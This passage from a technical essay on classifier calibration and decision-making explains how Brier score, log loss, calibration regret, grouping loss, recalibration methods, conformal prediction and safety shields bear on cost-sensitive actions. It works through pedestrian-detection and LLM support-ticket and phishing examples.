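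| Accuracy | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| Brier score | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| Log loss | 0.093 | 0.101 |
| Cost to the probability-based controller (k = 100) | 12,020 | 2,160 |

Lower is better for the last three rows. Both scores rank A first, although A's errors cost more than five times as much with this controller. This happens because each score averages over many thresholds, most of which the car will never use.

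### The Brier score and log loss as averages over thresholds

The quantity that they average is the expected regret, here written R(c), with a false alarm costing c, a miss costing 1 − c and an action threshold of c. Flores and colleagues build on two results from the 1960s:

$$\text{Brier} = 2\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

(Their statement of the first result omits the factor of 2, but their proof includes it. It doesn't affect rankings.)

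For example, if the classifier gives a mailbox a 0.2 chance of being a pedestrian, the car stops needlessly at every threshold c from 0 to 0.2, with a loss of c each time. The integral of c from 0 to 0.2 is 0.02, and twice that is 0.04, the squared error. For log loss, the integral of c/(c(1 − c)) over the same range is −ln(0.8), or 0.223, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer.

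The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so half of its weight goes to thresholds above 0.5, which are appropriate only if a needless stop is worse than hitting a pedestrian. Less than 1% goes to thresholds below 0.0099, which are appropriate if hitting a pedestrian is more than 100 times as bad as a needless stop.

Log loss gives extreme thresholds more weight, because c(1 − c) is small near 0 and 1. It weights the logarithm of the cost ratio k evenly, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 1 to 10. This weighting is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but it still includes many irrelevant thresholds.

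Splitting the two scores by threshold shows where A gets its advantage:

| Thresholds | Classifier with the lower regret | Its advantage in Brier score | Its advantage in log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 to 0.088 | B | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| 0.088 to 0.98 | A | 0.017 | 0.047 |

Outside these ranges, the two classifiers lead to the same actions. B is better over only about 9% of the thresholds, but those thresholds correspond to every cost ratio from 10.4 to 999. Log loss gives those ratios enough weight to bring the two classifiers' scores close together, but not enough to put B ahead.

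AUC-ROC has a similar problem. For calibrated models, it can also be written as an average of regret over thresholds, but the model's own scores determine the weights. Comparing two models by AUC-ROC therefore assesses each under a different mix of misclassification costs, which neither the engineer nor the public has chosen.

### Scoring over the thresholds in use

An engineer who knows the threshold can simply add up the cost of the controller's actions on the test set. Medical researchers do something equivalent in decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit at each threshold t:

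$$\text{net benefit}(t) = \text{share of true alarms} - \frac{t}{1-t}\times \text{share of false alarms}.$$

At the car's threshold of 1/101, each needless stop cancels one hundredth of a correct stop for a pedestrian. The net benefit is 0.0880 with A, 0.0978 with B and 0.0910 if the car stops for every object, so A is again worse than using no classifier.

Often the engineer knows only a range. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the regret over that range alone, from a to b. Their bounded Brier score is easy to compute. One raises every probability below a to a, lowers every probability above b to b, and leaves the rest unchanged. This operation is called clipping. The average regret over the range is then

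$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\big]\Big\},$$

where the second term is the score that perfect predictions would get after clipping. (The factor of 2 is again missing from their statement.) Clipping removes only differences that can't affect the action. If every plausible threshold is below 0.048, the car stops for an object at 0.20 just as it does for one at 0.90, so both can become 0.048.

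For cost ratios between about 20 and 500, a is 0.002 and b is 0.048. The average regret is 0.0118 for A and 0.0039 for B. A bounded log loss, which weights the logarithm of the cost ratio evenly within the range, gives 0.0119 for A and 0.0027 for B. B ranks first on both bounded scores because lower is better.

The same change can reverse a ranking on real data. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for use in deciding who should take tamoxifen. They scored each model over the disputed range of treatment thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%. Two of the models used XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, and one of these had an internal decision threshold of 2% during training:

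| Model | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier score | Bounded log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost with a 2% threshold | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is much worse by the ordinary scores. But within the range that doctors argue about, its regret is about a fifth lower, and it also beats two simpler logistic models. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the range don't affect this ranking.

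However, a bounded score does not measure errors outside its range. With b = 0.048, a model could report a probability of 0.05 or 0.95 for the same pedestrian and get the same score. This is harmless while the controller's thresholds stay within the range, but an engineer who later uses the classifier for another purpose, such as deciding when to sound the horn, would have to score it again.

### Calibration regret and grouping loss

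To decide whether to correct a classifier or replace it, an engineer needs to know the sources of its avoidable cost at the threshold as well as the total. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide this cost into two parts by comparing three controllers. The first acts on the reported probabilities. The second replaces each reported probability with the observed frequency among cases that received it, as perfect recalibration would. The third knows the true probability for each individual input. The calibration regret is the difference in cost between the first and second controllers. The difference between the second and third comes from grouping loss, which arises when a classifier gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ.

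Calibration regret has a simple formula. Suppose that objects with reported probability p are pedestrians with frequency q. Per object, the average costs of driving on and stopping then differ by

$$|kq-(1-q)| = (1+k)\,|q-t^*|, \qquad t^*=\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

The controller incurs this difference only if p and q are on opposite sides of the threshold. If they are on the same side, it takes the right action for the group despite the error. A classifier that reported 0.3 for objects that were pedestrians 90% of the time would be much worse calibrated than A, but at this threshold its error would not change the controller's action.

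For A's high group, 0.98 and 0.978 are both above the threshold, so the regret is zero. In the low group, the two values are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the regret per object is 101 × (0.01319 − 0.00990) = 0.332, or 3,020 over 9,100 objects.

Recalibrating A gives the same figure. After correction, the car stops for every object, and the total cost falls from 12,020 to 9,000. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule based only on a classifier's output can do better than recalibrating it and applying t*. With A this is easy to check, because A reports only two values and there are only four possible rules:

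| Objects at 0.98 | Objects at 0.001 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Drive on | 12,020 |
| Stop | Stop | 9,000 |
| Drive on | Stop | 96,980 |
| Drive on | Drive on | 100,000 |

At best, A therefore matches a car with no classifier. Even then, it costs more than four times as much as B, which needs no correction.

Estimates of calibration regret can be imprecise because a few rare events account for most of the cost. Here the estimate of 3,020 depends on the 120 pedestrians found in A's low group. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 900 to 5,200, so the engineer can be fairly sure that recalibration helps, but not of how much it helps.

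Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their approach on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of calibration regret explained 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved the decisions. ECE and three other calibration measures predicted the improvement very poorly. The formula implies this, because those measures count every gap between p and q, whether or not a threshold lies in it.

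### What recalibration leaves behind

A's remaining cost comes from its low group, which mixes objects that have different chances of being pedestrians. Suppose the 7,850 objects B scores at 0.00127 are all in that group. The group's other 1,250 objects then include 110 pedestrians, or 8.8%. A gives both kinds of object the same score, so the car has to treat them alike. If the car could tell them apart, it would stop for the 1,250 and drive past the 7,850, and A's total cost would fall from 9,000 to 2,160. Grouping loss therefore accounts for at least 6,840 of A's original 12,020, more than twice as much as miscalibration does.

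The usual measure of grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same reported probability. The resulting cost depends on where those true probabilities lie, so the variance (V) gives only a range. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the cost per case is at most

$$\frac{1+k}{2}\Big(\sqrt{V+(q-t^*)^2}-|q-t^*|\Big).$$

They also give a lower limit, which is zero if V is small enough that all the true probabilities could be on the same side of the threshold. In A's low group, V is about 0.0009 under the assumption above, so the cost per object must be between 0 and 1.35. The actual cost is 0.75. The upper limit of 1.35 isn't very informative, since the cost of stopping for every object in the group is only 0.99 per object. The upper limit is exact when the threshold is 0.5 and looser at extreme thresholds like the car's.

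The formula is more useful for finding the groups where mixing different objects could do the most harm. For a given variance, the upper limit is highest when q equals the threshold, and it shrinks as q moves away. A's low group is a bad case because its frequency of 1.3% is so close to the 0.99% threshold. If the group were 40% pedestrians, the car would stop for nearly all the objects in it even with perfect information, so mixing them would do much less harm.

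In the hate-speech experiments, the midpoint of the two limits explained about half of the variation in what more extensive retraining added beyond recalibration. No calibration measure explained more than a tenth of it, and neither did the Brier score or AUC. The sum of the two kinds of regret explained 83% of the total gain from fine-tuning, which here meant retraining the network's last layer. An engineer can therefore estimate both parts before retraining. The estimate of the grouping part is much rougher, and it tends to be too low because it can detect only differences between regions of the input that the estimator has separated.

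### TypedBench: acting on labels and on probabilities

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on the actions of real decision models. It tests Jev, three sizes of an open model family called Kev, and two versions of Laya, another open model. Programs written for the benchmark generate support tickets, emails and other items, because the models may have seen public datasets in training. Each question states the rule that determines its correct answer.

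In the hardest test, the models assigned each of 500 support tickets a priority from 0 to 4. A ticket starts at 0 if the customer only has a question, 1 if they want something done, and 2 if they are blocked or money is at stake. It gains a level if the customer is angry and another if they have a gold or enterprise account. For example, an angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address gets a 3.

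Sharma and colleagues compared a label-based controller, which used the model's top answer, with a probability-based controller, which chose the priority level with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty was 2 units for each level too low and 1 unit for each level too high. The table gives the penalty per 10,000 tickets. The accuracy is the median across several wordings of the rule, while the penalties are for one standard wording.

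| Model | Accuracy | Cost using the top answer | Cost using the probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 87.4% | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev 9B | 56.5% | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev 4B | 44.6% | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Laya (decision version) | 38.3% | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya (English version) | 34.3% | 12,740 | 11,840 |
| Kev 0.8B | 28.2% | 13,580 | 9,860 |

For the label-based controller, ranking the models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost. For the probability-based controller, Kev 9B costs 59% more than Kev 4B, although it is 12 points more accurate. The usual probability scores would not have revealed this, because Kev 9B has the better log loss (1.025 against 1.153) and the better ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for ordered answers. Calibration error doesn't distinguish the models either, because each model's ECE was 2.8 times what chance would produce.

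Accuracy is still a fairly good guide overall. It puts 12 of the 15 pairs of models in the right order for the probability-based controller, and Jev has the lowest cost with either controller. But Jev's cost is more than twice as high when the controller uses its probabilities, so an engineer who chose Jev would also have to decide whether the controller should use them.

How the controller picks a level helps explain these results. Moving a ticket up one level reduces the loss by 2 units if the true priority is higher and increases it by 1 if it isn't. The controller therefore moves up whenever more than a third of the probability is above the current level. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to level 2 and 0.4 to level 3. If these probabilities are right, the expected loss is 0.6 for level 3 and 0.8 for level 2, so the controller correctly picks level 3. If the model is underconfident and level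 2 is right 90% of the time, the controller still picks level 3, but the expected loss is now 0.9 for level 3 and only 0.2 for level 2.

Jev was underconfident in this way. The temperature that best corrected its probabilities was 0.66, which makes them more extreme. Jev's top answer had been right for most of the tickets that the controller moved away from it. The controller also moved half of the tickets that Kev 9B had answered correctly.

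Underconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Kev 4B was more underconfident than either by the same measure (its best temperature was 0.50), yet it gained the most from the switch. The direction of the errors probably matters too. Dividing each label-based cost by the error rate gives about 1.6 units per wrong answer for Kev 4B and 1.1 for Kev 9B. An answer one level too low adds 2 units and an answer one level too high adds 1, so Kev 4B's errors were probably mostly too low and Kev 9B's mostly too high. Raising priorities would then correct many of Kev 4B's errors and add to Kev 9B's. Jev also tended to overrate minor requests.

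These effects are larger than sampling error would explain. The 500 tickets came from only 15 templates, so Sharma and colleagues resampled whole templates to calculate their intervals. Using the probabilities raised Kev 9B's cost by 2,530 to 3,800 and lowered Kev 4B's by 2,140 to 5,780. The increases grew as the costs of the two kinds of error became more unequal. When setting a priority too low was 20 times as bad as setting it too high, using the probabilities multiplied the cost by 6.5 for Jev and 2.6 for Kev 9B.

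### A filter that flags nearly everything

The phishing test is closer to the crosswalk example. Of its 500 emails, 257 were attacks. A missed attack counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the action threshold was 1/21, or 4.8%.

Jev's labels were right for 98.4% of the emails. The label-based controller's errors cost 3,200 per 10,000 emails, which implies that it missed eight attacks and raised no false alarms. The probability-based controller flagged 498 of the 500 emails. It caught every attack but let through only two of the 243 legitimate messages, at a cost of 4,820 per 10,000 emails. Flagging every email without a classifier would have cost 4,860.

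Jev separated the attacks from the legitimate mail very well, but it gave nearly all the legitimate mail a probability above 4.8%. The best-fitting temperature was 0.21, which would change a reported 10% to about 0.003%. The controller would then flag only emails with a reported probability above roughly 35%.

A smaller model, Kev 0.8B, had the same problem on an easier question, whether a customer was angry. Its labels were almost always right, and acting on them cost only 70 per 10,000 tickets. Missing an angry customer cost six times as much as a false alarm, so the controller treated a customer as angry when the model's probability of anger was above 1/7. All of the model's probabilities were above 1/7, so the controller treated every customer as angry, which cost 3,560 per 10,000 tickets.

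For less accurate models, using probabilities instead of labels can appear to cut costs sharply. Kev 9B's cost on the phishing test fell from 48,800 with labels to 4,860 with probabilities. But flagging everything also costs 4,860, so the controller was getting no value from the model. It therefore makes sense to compare a controller with the best fixed action as well as with other controllers.

The phishing result is less certain than the ticket result. On the original 500 emails, the extra cost of using Jev's probabilities was within sampling error. Sharma and colleagues then generated 3,000 new emails and found a similar extra cost, but it came from a single email template and was not significant when they resampled whole templates.

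All the TypedBench results are also limited because fixed rules determine the labels. The true probability of each answer is therefore 0 or 1, and an accurate model is underconfident whenever it gives the right answer a probability below 1. Real emails can be ambiguous, and real customers don't write from templates. DistilBERT, a small language model, answered every ticket and phishing question correctly after training on other items from the same generators. Real exam questions are much harder for Jev, which got only about half of 1,700 right in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It was also overconfident on most of the public datasets where Deußer and colleagues had it choose an option. TypedBench is good evidence that a controller can lose money by acting on an accurate model's probabilities, but weak evidence of how often this happens with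 real traffic, or whether the probabilities will be too high or too low.

### When the more accurate model is also cheaper

The best evidence for choosing by accuracy comes from Minderer and colleagues, who asked which of two image classifiers to use when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They considered a system that can accept the classifier's answer or abstain at a fixed cost, for example by sending a scan to a doctor. They compared eight pairs of models over a wide range of costs and abstention rates.

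The more accurate model had the lower cost in most settings. One pair of Vision Transformers had error rates of 11.8% and 19.4%, and the more accurate one had the higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010). It still had the lower cost at every cost setting and abstention rate tested. In a pair from the BiT family, the more accurate model had the lower cost as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of images. Minderer and colleagues also compared two models, one with an error rate 0.03 lower and the other with an ECE 0.03 lower. The more accurate model still had the lower cost in most practical settings, and the better-calibrated one did so only in a few cases with very high abstention rates.

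The design of this comparison favours accuracy in two ways. First, it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although missing a pedestrian is far worse than stopping for a mailbox. Second, both models in a pair abstain on the same share of images, such as the 20% on which each is least confident. Only the order of each model's confidences then matters, as it did for the remote operator with a quota.

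A controller with a fixed threshold doesn't have this protection, as GPT-6 Sol's answers to the medical exam questions showed. Minderer and colleagues' result therefore applies well to a team of doctors who can review a fixed number of scans a day, but less well to a car that must decide about each object from its probability. Minderer and colleagues also note that real costs may give different results.

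A perfectly calibrated forecaster can also be much less useful than a slightly miscalibrated one that is more informative. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give an example with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always reports 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. The other reports 100% on 99% of rainy days and 0% on 99% of dry days. On the remaining days it reports 49% or 51% and is slightly miscalibrated, because it rains on 51% of the days it puts at 49% and on 49% of the days it puts at 51%.

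The second forecaster is better for every decision. In the earlier umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet has a loss of 0.9. Someone using the first forecaster carries an umbrella every day, for an average loss of 0.05. Someone using the second carries it needlessly only on the few dry days with a forecast of 49% or 51%, for an average loss of 0.0005. The miscalibration can change an action only if the threshold is between 49% and 51%, and even then it adds just 0.0001 to the average daily loss.

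To compare forecasters in general, Feng and colleagues define the informativeness gap as the largest advantage one forecaster has over another in any decision problem, with problems scaled so that no action's payoff varies by more than 1 between the two outcomes. The gap can change when the two forecasters are swapped. The forecaster that always reports 50% has a gap of zero over the other one, because it doesn't do better in any problem.

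The gap between A and B is positive in both directions, so neither classifier is better for every decision. Feng and colleagues' formula for the gap reduces to twice the largest difference in regret at any single threshold. A's largest advantage over B is 0.028, at a threshold of 0.2, and B's largest advantage over A is 0.022, at a threshold of 0.001. A rule that picked the classifier with the larger gap would choose A.

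B is the better choice for the car because the car's threshold is 0.0099. A puts 9,100 objects on the wrong side of that threshold, and among them it can't separate the roughly 110 pedestrians the car should stop for from thousands of mailboxes. By contrast, the second weather forecaster's errors are tiny, affect 1% of days and matter only to someone for whom a false alarm and a miss are almost equally bad.

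## Choosing a correction, or a controller that does not need the probabilities

Recalibrating classifier A would cut the car's loss of 12,020 units by 3,020, and replacing A with B would cut it by 9,860. An engineer who has a classifier like B should use it. Often, though, the engineer has only one classifier and has to decide how much work to put into it. The easiest repairs adjust the probabilities, or the threshold, after the classifier has produced its output. Improving the classifier itself takes more data and computing. The engineer can also build a controller that doesn't rely on the raw probabilities.

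### Recalibrating the probabilities

Recalibration fits a function that turns each reported probability into a corrected one, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The steps are:

1. Collect labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and split them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Fit the function to the calibration set.
3. On the test set, compare the Brier score and the controller's total cost before and after the correction.

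In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) advise against judging a correction by ECE, because a model that always reports the base rate would score almost perfectly. They use the Brier score instead. A correction computed only from the classifier's output can't add information, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

Temperature scaling is the simplest method. The engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Suppose that A's calibration set has the same counts as the earlier table, with pedestrians making up 97.8% of the high group and 1.32% of the low group. A's probabilities of 0.98 and 0.001 correspond to scores of 3.89 and −6.91 (the logarithms of the odds). Trying several temperatures gives:

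| Temperature | High group | Low group | Log loss | Action for the low group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.0010 | 0.0934 | Drive on |
| 1.25 | 0.957 | 0.0040 | 0.0801 | Drive on |
| 1.52 | 0.928 | 0.0105 | 0.0760 | Stop |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.0307 | 0.0857 | Stop |

The best temperature is about 1.52. It raises the low group's probability just above the threshold of 0.0099, so the car stops for that group and the total penalty falls to 9,000. But both groups' probabilities are still wrong. If a missed pedestrian were 80 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold would be 0.0123, and the car would drive past the low group when it should stop.

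A temperature can only move probabilities towards one half or away from it. A's low group needs a temperature of 1.60 and its high group needs 1.03, so any single value is a compromise. Platt scaling adds an offset by replacing each score z with az + b, and fits both numbers by minimising log loss. Fitting it to A gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.87, which reproduce the observed frequencies of 0.978 and 0.0132. Two numbers can always fit two groups exactly, but some error would remain for a classifier that reports many different probabilities. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. On 104 two-class datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that adding an offset clearly improved on temperature scaling.

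Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the reported probability rises. It sorts the cases by reported probability and merges neighbours whenever a higher probability goes with a lower frequency. If five cases with rising probabilities have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that this method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the probabilities, but is more prone to overfitting.

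Overfitting is dangerous when events are rare. If B's calibration set had 1,000 objects, its lowest group would contain about 785, with one pedestrian on average and a 37% chance of having none. If it had none, isotonic regression would correct 0.00127 to zero, and the car would drive past those objects no matter how bad a collision would be.

### Which recalibration method to use

The 2017 study by Guo and colleagues also made temperature scaling popular. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised the ECE to 25.5%. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to fit, and the calibration set had only 5,000 images.

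Berta and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and ranked methods by Brier score. On two-class image tasks, making no correction beat fewer than 20% of the correction methods. On older types of tabular model, it beat about half of them, and methods that sort predictions into bins made the probabilities worse. The best methods overall for two classes were Platt scaling and two closely related methods. Platt scaling did well only when fitted to the log odds. Fitting it directly to the probabilities, as scikit-learn does, was worse than no correction on the older tabular models.

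Standard isotonic regression did worse in these tests than a smoothed version. But it led to the best decisions of the five recalibration methods that Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared on hate-speech detection. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), it was also the best method for four of five models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Temperature scaling failed there. The study attributes this to class weighting, which gives the rarer class more influence in training and had pushed the probabilities into two peaks. Temperature scaling also has no offset, which may have mattered because weighting a class multiplies its odds by a roughly constant factor.

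Platt scaling is a sensible first choice for two classes, though these results don't justify a single default for every system. Isotonic regression is worth trying if the calibration set has many events near the action threshold. The engineer can fit both in seconds and keep whichever gives the lower cost on the test set.

### Errors that differ by class or question

A temperature also fails when the error depends on something that isn't reflected in the score. Jev's best temperature was 0.66 for the support tickets but 0.21 for the phishing emails. At 0.21, the controller would flag emails with a reported probability above 35%. Using the ticket temperature would lower that threshold to 12%, and the controller would wrongly flag many legitimate emails if their reported probabilities lay between the two thresholds. Each question therefore needs its own temperature, fitted to cases of that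 question in the wording the system will use.

If a car's classifier reports too little probability for pedestrians and too much for animals, a single temperature can't raise the first and lower the second at the same score. Vector scaling can, because it fits a separate factor and offset for each class. Another option is to fit a two-class correction for each class and rescale the results to add up to 1. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, warn that the rescaling can undo the calibration. In Berta and colleagues' tests, the two-class corrections worked well with three classes, but as the number of classes grew, they fell behind methods designed for many classes.

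### Moving the threshold

Instead of correcting the probabilities, the engineer can leave them alone and change the number with which the controller compares them. If the right temperature is T, the corrected odds are the reported odds raised to the power 1/T. The car should stop when the corrected odds are at least 1/k, which is the same as

$$\text{reported odds} \ge k^{-T}.$$

With k = 100 and T = 2, the car should stop for any object with reported odds of at least 1 to 10,000. A car that follows this rule takes the same actions as one that corrects every probability and uses the threshold of 0.0099.

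Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove more generally that if the observed frequency never falls as the reported probability rises, some threshold on the raw probabilities does as well as full recalibration. The engineer can use the lowest reported probability at which the observed frequency reaches the action threshold. For A that is 0.001, so the car stops for every object, as it does after recalibration.

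Moving the threshold takes as much data as correcting the probabilities, because finding the crossing point means estimating the same curve. If two halves of the calibration set give very different thresholds, there are probably too few cases near the crossing point.

The equivalence doesn't hold if the curve falls anywhere. Suppose that 3% of the objects given a probability of 0.05 are pedestrians, but only 0.5% of those given 0.2 are, perhaps because the classifier is unsure about statues. The car should stop for the first group and drive past the second, but no single threshold can make it do both. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression don't help, because neither can reverse the order of two scores. Histogram binning can, because it replaces each group's probability with the observed frequency of pedestrians in that group.

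A moved threshold also works for only one decision. If k changes, the engineer has to look up a new crossing point, whereas corrected probabilities only need the new threshold 1/(1 + k). A controller that adds up costs over several classes, or uses the probabilities to update a belief over time, needs the corrected probabilities.

### Separating the cases that the classifier mixes together

After recalibration, A still costs 9,000 because of grouping loss, which the engineer can reduce only with information beyond the score.

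The cheapest way is to recalibrate within subgroups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs into regions, then replace each reported probability with the observed frequency among cases that have the same score and are in the same region. In A's low group, suppose that half of the 9,100 objects were seen at night, and that these include 100 of the 120 pedestrians:

| Low group | Objects | Pedestrians | Frequency | Action | Cost |
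| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night | 4,550 | 100 | 2.2% | Stop | 4,450 |
| Day | 4,550 | 20 | 0.44% | Drive on | 2,000 |

Adding the 20 needless stops in the high group brings the total to 6,470, a useful improvement on 9,000, although B's total is still only a third as large. The regions are hard to choose. The method is ordinary histogram binning if there is only one region, but if there are too many, each contains too few pedestrians for a reliable frequency, and the gains disappear on the test set.

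Fine-tuning goes further by retraining part of the network on cases from the task. The hate-speech experiments compared it with recalibration, the subgroup method, and stacking, which trains a second model on the inputs and the first model's probabilities. Fine-tuning and stacking gave the largest gains, followed by the subgroup method and then the recalibration methods. The more elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, which suggests that little more could be gained from the score alone.

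Fine-tuning helped where the estimate of avoidable cost described earlier was high. But the calibration part of that estimate alone explained 60% of the variation in fine-tuning's gain, so recalibration could have achieved some of the gain with very little effort. The engineer should therefore recalibrate first, estimate the remaining grouping regret, and compare only that with the price of new data and training. For A, the remaining regret is at least 6,840 per 10,000 objects, equivalent to 68 missed pedestrians, so retraining would be worth a lot.

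These experiments covered only one kind of language task, so the exact figures may not carry over to a car's camera. Stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression, but isotonic regression takes so little that stacking may still be practical.

The engineer can also weight the training by the costs, as in Elkan's rebalancing method. This distorts the probabilities, as the telephone-customer study shows, and the engineer has to retrain the model whenever the costs change. Weighting can't be used on a model that is available only through a supplier's interface. Huang and colleagues add that training methods designed to improve calibration often reduce accuracy. A model retrained by any of these methods needs the same calibration tests as the old one.

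### A network that answers only yes or no

A controller that only decides whether to stop a car doesn't need an exact probability. Ullah and colleagues propose training a network to output the yes-or-no answer the controller does need. Their rule for stopping, holding speed or accelerating has two thresholds, so it needs two such networks.

Ullah and colleagues tested the stopping decision on images cropped from KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a car. The yes/no network is trained on examples marked "above" or "below" the threshold, so each image needs a probability. They gave sharp pictures of pedestrians a probability of 1, then blurred the pictures at three increasing levels and gave those 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. They trained the yes/no network separately for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and compared it with a network trained to report the probabilities. The yes/no network's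 error rates hardly changed with the threshold, while the other network's changed a great deal.

This is weak evidence that the yes/no network is better. The blurring levels are guesses at how often people would disagree about an image, and blurring doesn't change whether the image shows a pedestrian. All four probabilities are at least 0.5, so a pedestrian image gets the same label at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, which may partly explain the steady results. The study also counts a high true negative rate against the network that reports probabilities, although a high rate normally means that a classifier correctly recognises objects that aren't pedestrians. The lowest threshold tested is also ten times the crosswalk's.

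An engineer could avoid the invented probabilities by training on what each object turned out to be, with the errors weighted by their costs. This produces the cost-weighted classifier described above, so the engineer must still train a new network if k changes from 100 to 200. Such a network fails its test if the share of pedestrians among the objects that get a "no" is above 0.0099.

### Labels with measured confusion rates

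If a classifier reports only a label, the engineer can still make the label safe to use by measuring how often each true class gets each label, then calculating how likely each class is given the label. Pedestrians make up 1.3% of the objects that A labels "not a pedestrian" and 3.0% (280 of 9,200) of those that B does. Both rates are above the stopping threshold of 0.0099, so a car using them would stop for every object with either classifier, at a cost of 9,000. For B this is far worse than the 2,160 it achieves with its probabilities, because the label combines the objects at 0.20 with those at 0.00127, and the measured rates can't separate them.

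Confusion rates are more useful for predicting how a whole system will behave. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* combines them with a model of a car. The road has 65 cells, and the car must stop just before the 57th if a pedestrian is beside that cell. At each step the classifier gives a label, the car changes its speed by at most one unit, and the confusion rates are used to set the probability of each possible next state. Software calculates the chance that the car stops where it should.

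In one case, the car starts at its top speed of 10. The classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. Both of the first two labels make the car slow down. To stop in time, it needs one of them at each of the first nine steps and the correct label at the tenth:

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09.$$

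(The paper prints 0.895, but the formula gives 0.0895.) A per-image success rate of two thirds becomes a 9% chance of stopping. Cars that started more slowly did better because they had more chances to recover from a wrong label. Making the classifier more likely to output "pedestrian" helped the car stop for pedestrians, but also made it stop more often for objects and empty sidewalks.

The calculation assumes that nothing on the sidewalk moves and that errors at different steps are independent. But a classifier that misses a figure in one dark image is likely to miss it in the next. The engineer can check the calculation by comparing the predicted rate of correct stops with the rate in simulated or recorded drives.

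### Prediction sets and safety shields

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, which it makes large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. For each of n calibration cases, record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
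3. For a new case, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that number.

With α = 0.01, this requires at least 99 calibration cases. If there are fewer, every set must contain every class.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. But it is an average over all cases. It doesn't give the probability that the set for this particular object is right, and it doesn't promise that 95% of *pedestrians* will have "pedestrian" in their sets. The crosswalk example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the car stops whenever the set contains "pedestrian", and that α is 0.05. The engineer can calculate the cut-off from all 10,000 objects or from the 1,000 pedestrians alone:

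| Cut-off based on | Classifier | Car stops for | Pedestrians missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All objects | A | Objects at 0.98 | 120 | 12,020 |
| All objects | B | Objects at 0.90 | 280 | 28,080 |
| Pedestrians only | A | Every object | 0 | 9,000 |
| Pedestrians only | B | Objects at 0.90 and 0.20 | 10 | 2,160 |

The sets in the first two rows contain the true class for 98.6% and 96.4% of objects, so both meet the 95% guarantee, but the costs are the same as with the plain labels. Basing the cut-off on pedestrians fixes this for B, but with A it makes the controller stop for everything, because A's outputs don't distinguish the pedestrians it misses from mailboxes.

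A safety shield blocks dangerous actions before the vehicle carries them out. It uses a model of how the vehicle moves to allow, in each state, only actions that keep the risk of an accident below a limit. If perception supplies a set of possible states, the shield allows only the actions that are acceptable in all of them.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested this on a simulated aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A small robot stood in for the aircraft. A network trained on the robot's camera images estimated which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot was in. They varied the coverage of the sets from 95% to 99.5% and compared the results with a shield that used only the network's top prediction.

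The sets generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but larger sets more often left it stuck, with no action that was acceptable in every state. At 95% coverage this was rare, and the aircraft completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At higher coverage it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. This kind of system therefore needs a safe fallback, such as halting or calling an operator. Getting stuck more and more often is the sign that the system isn't working.
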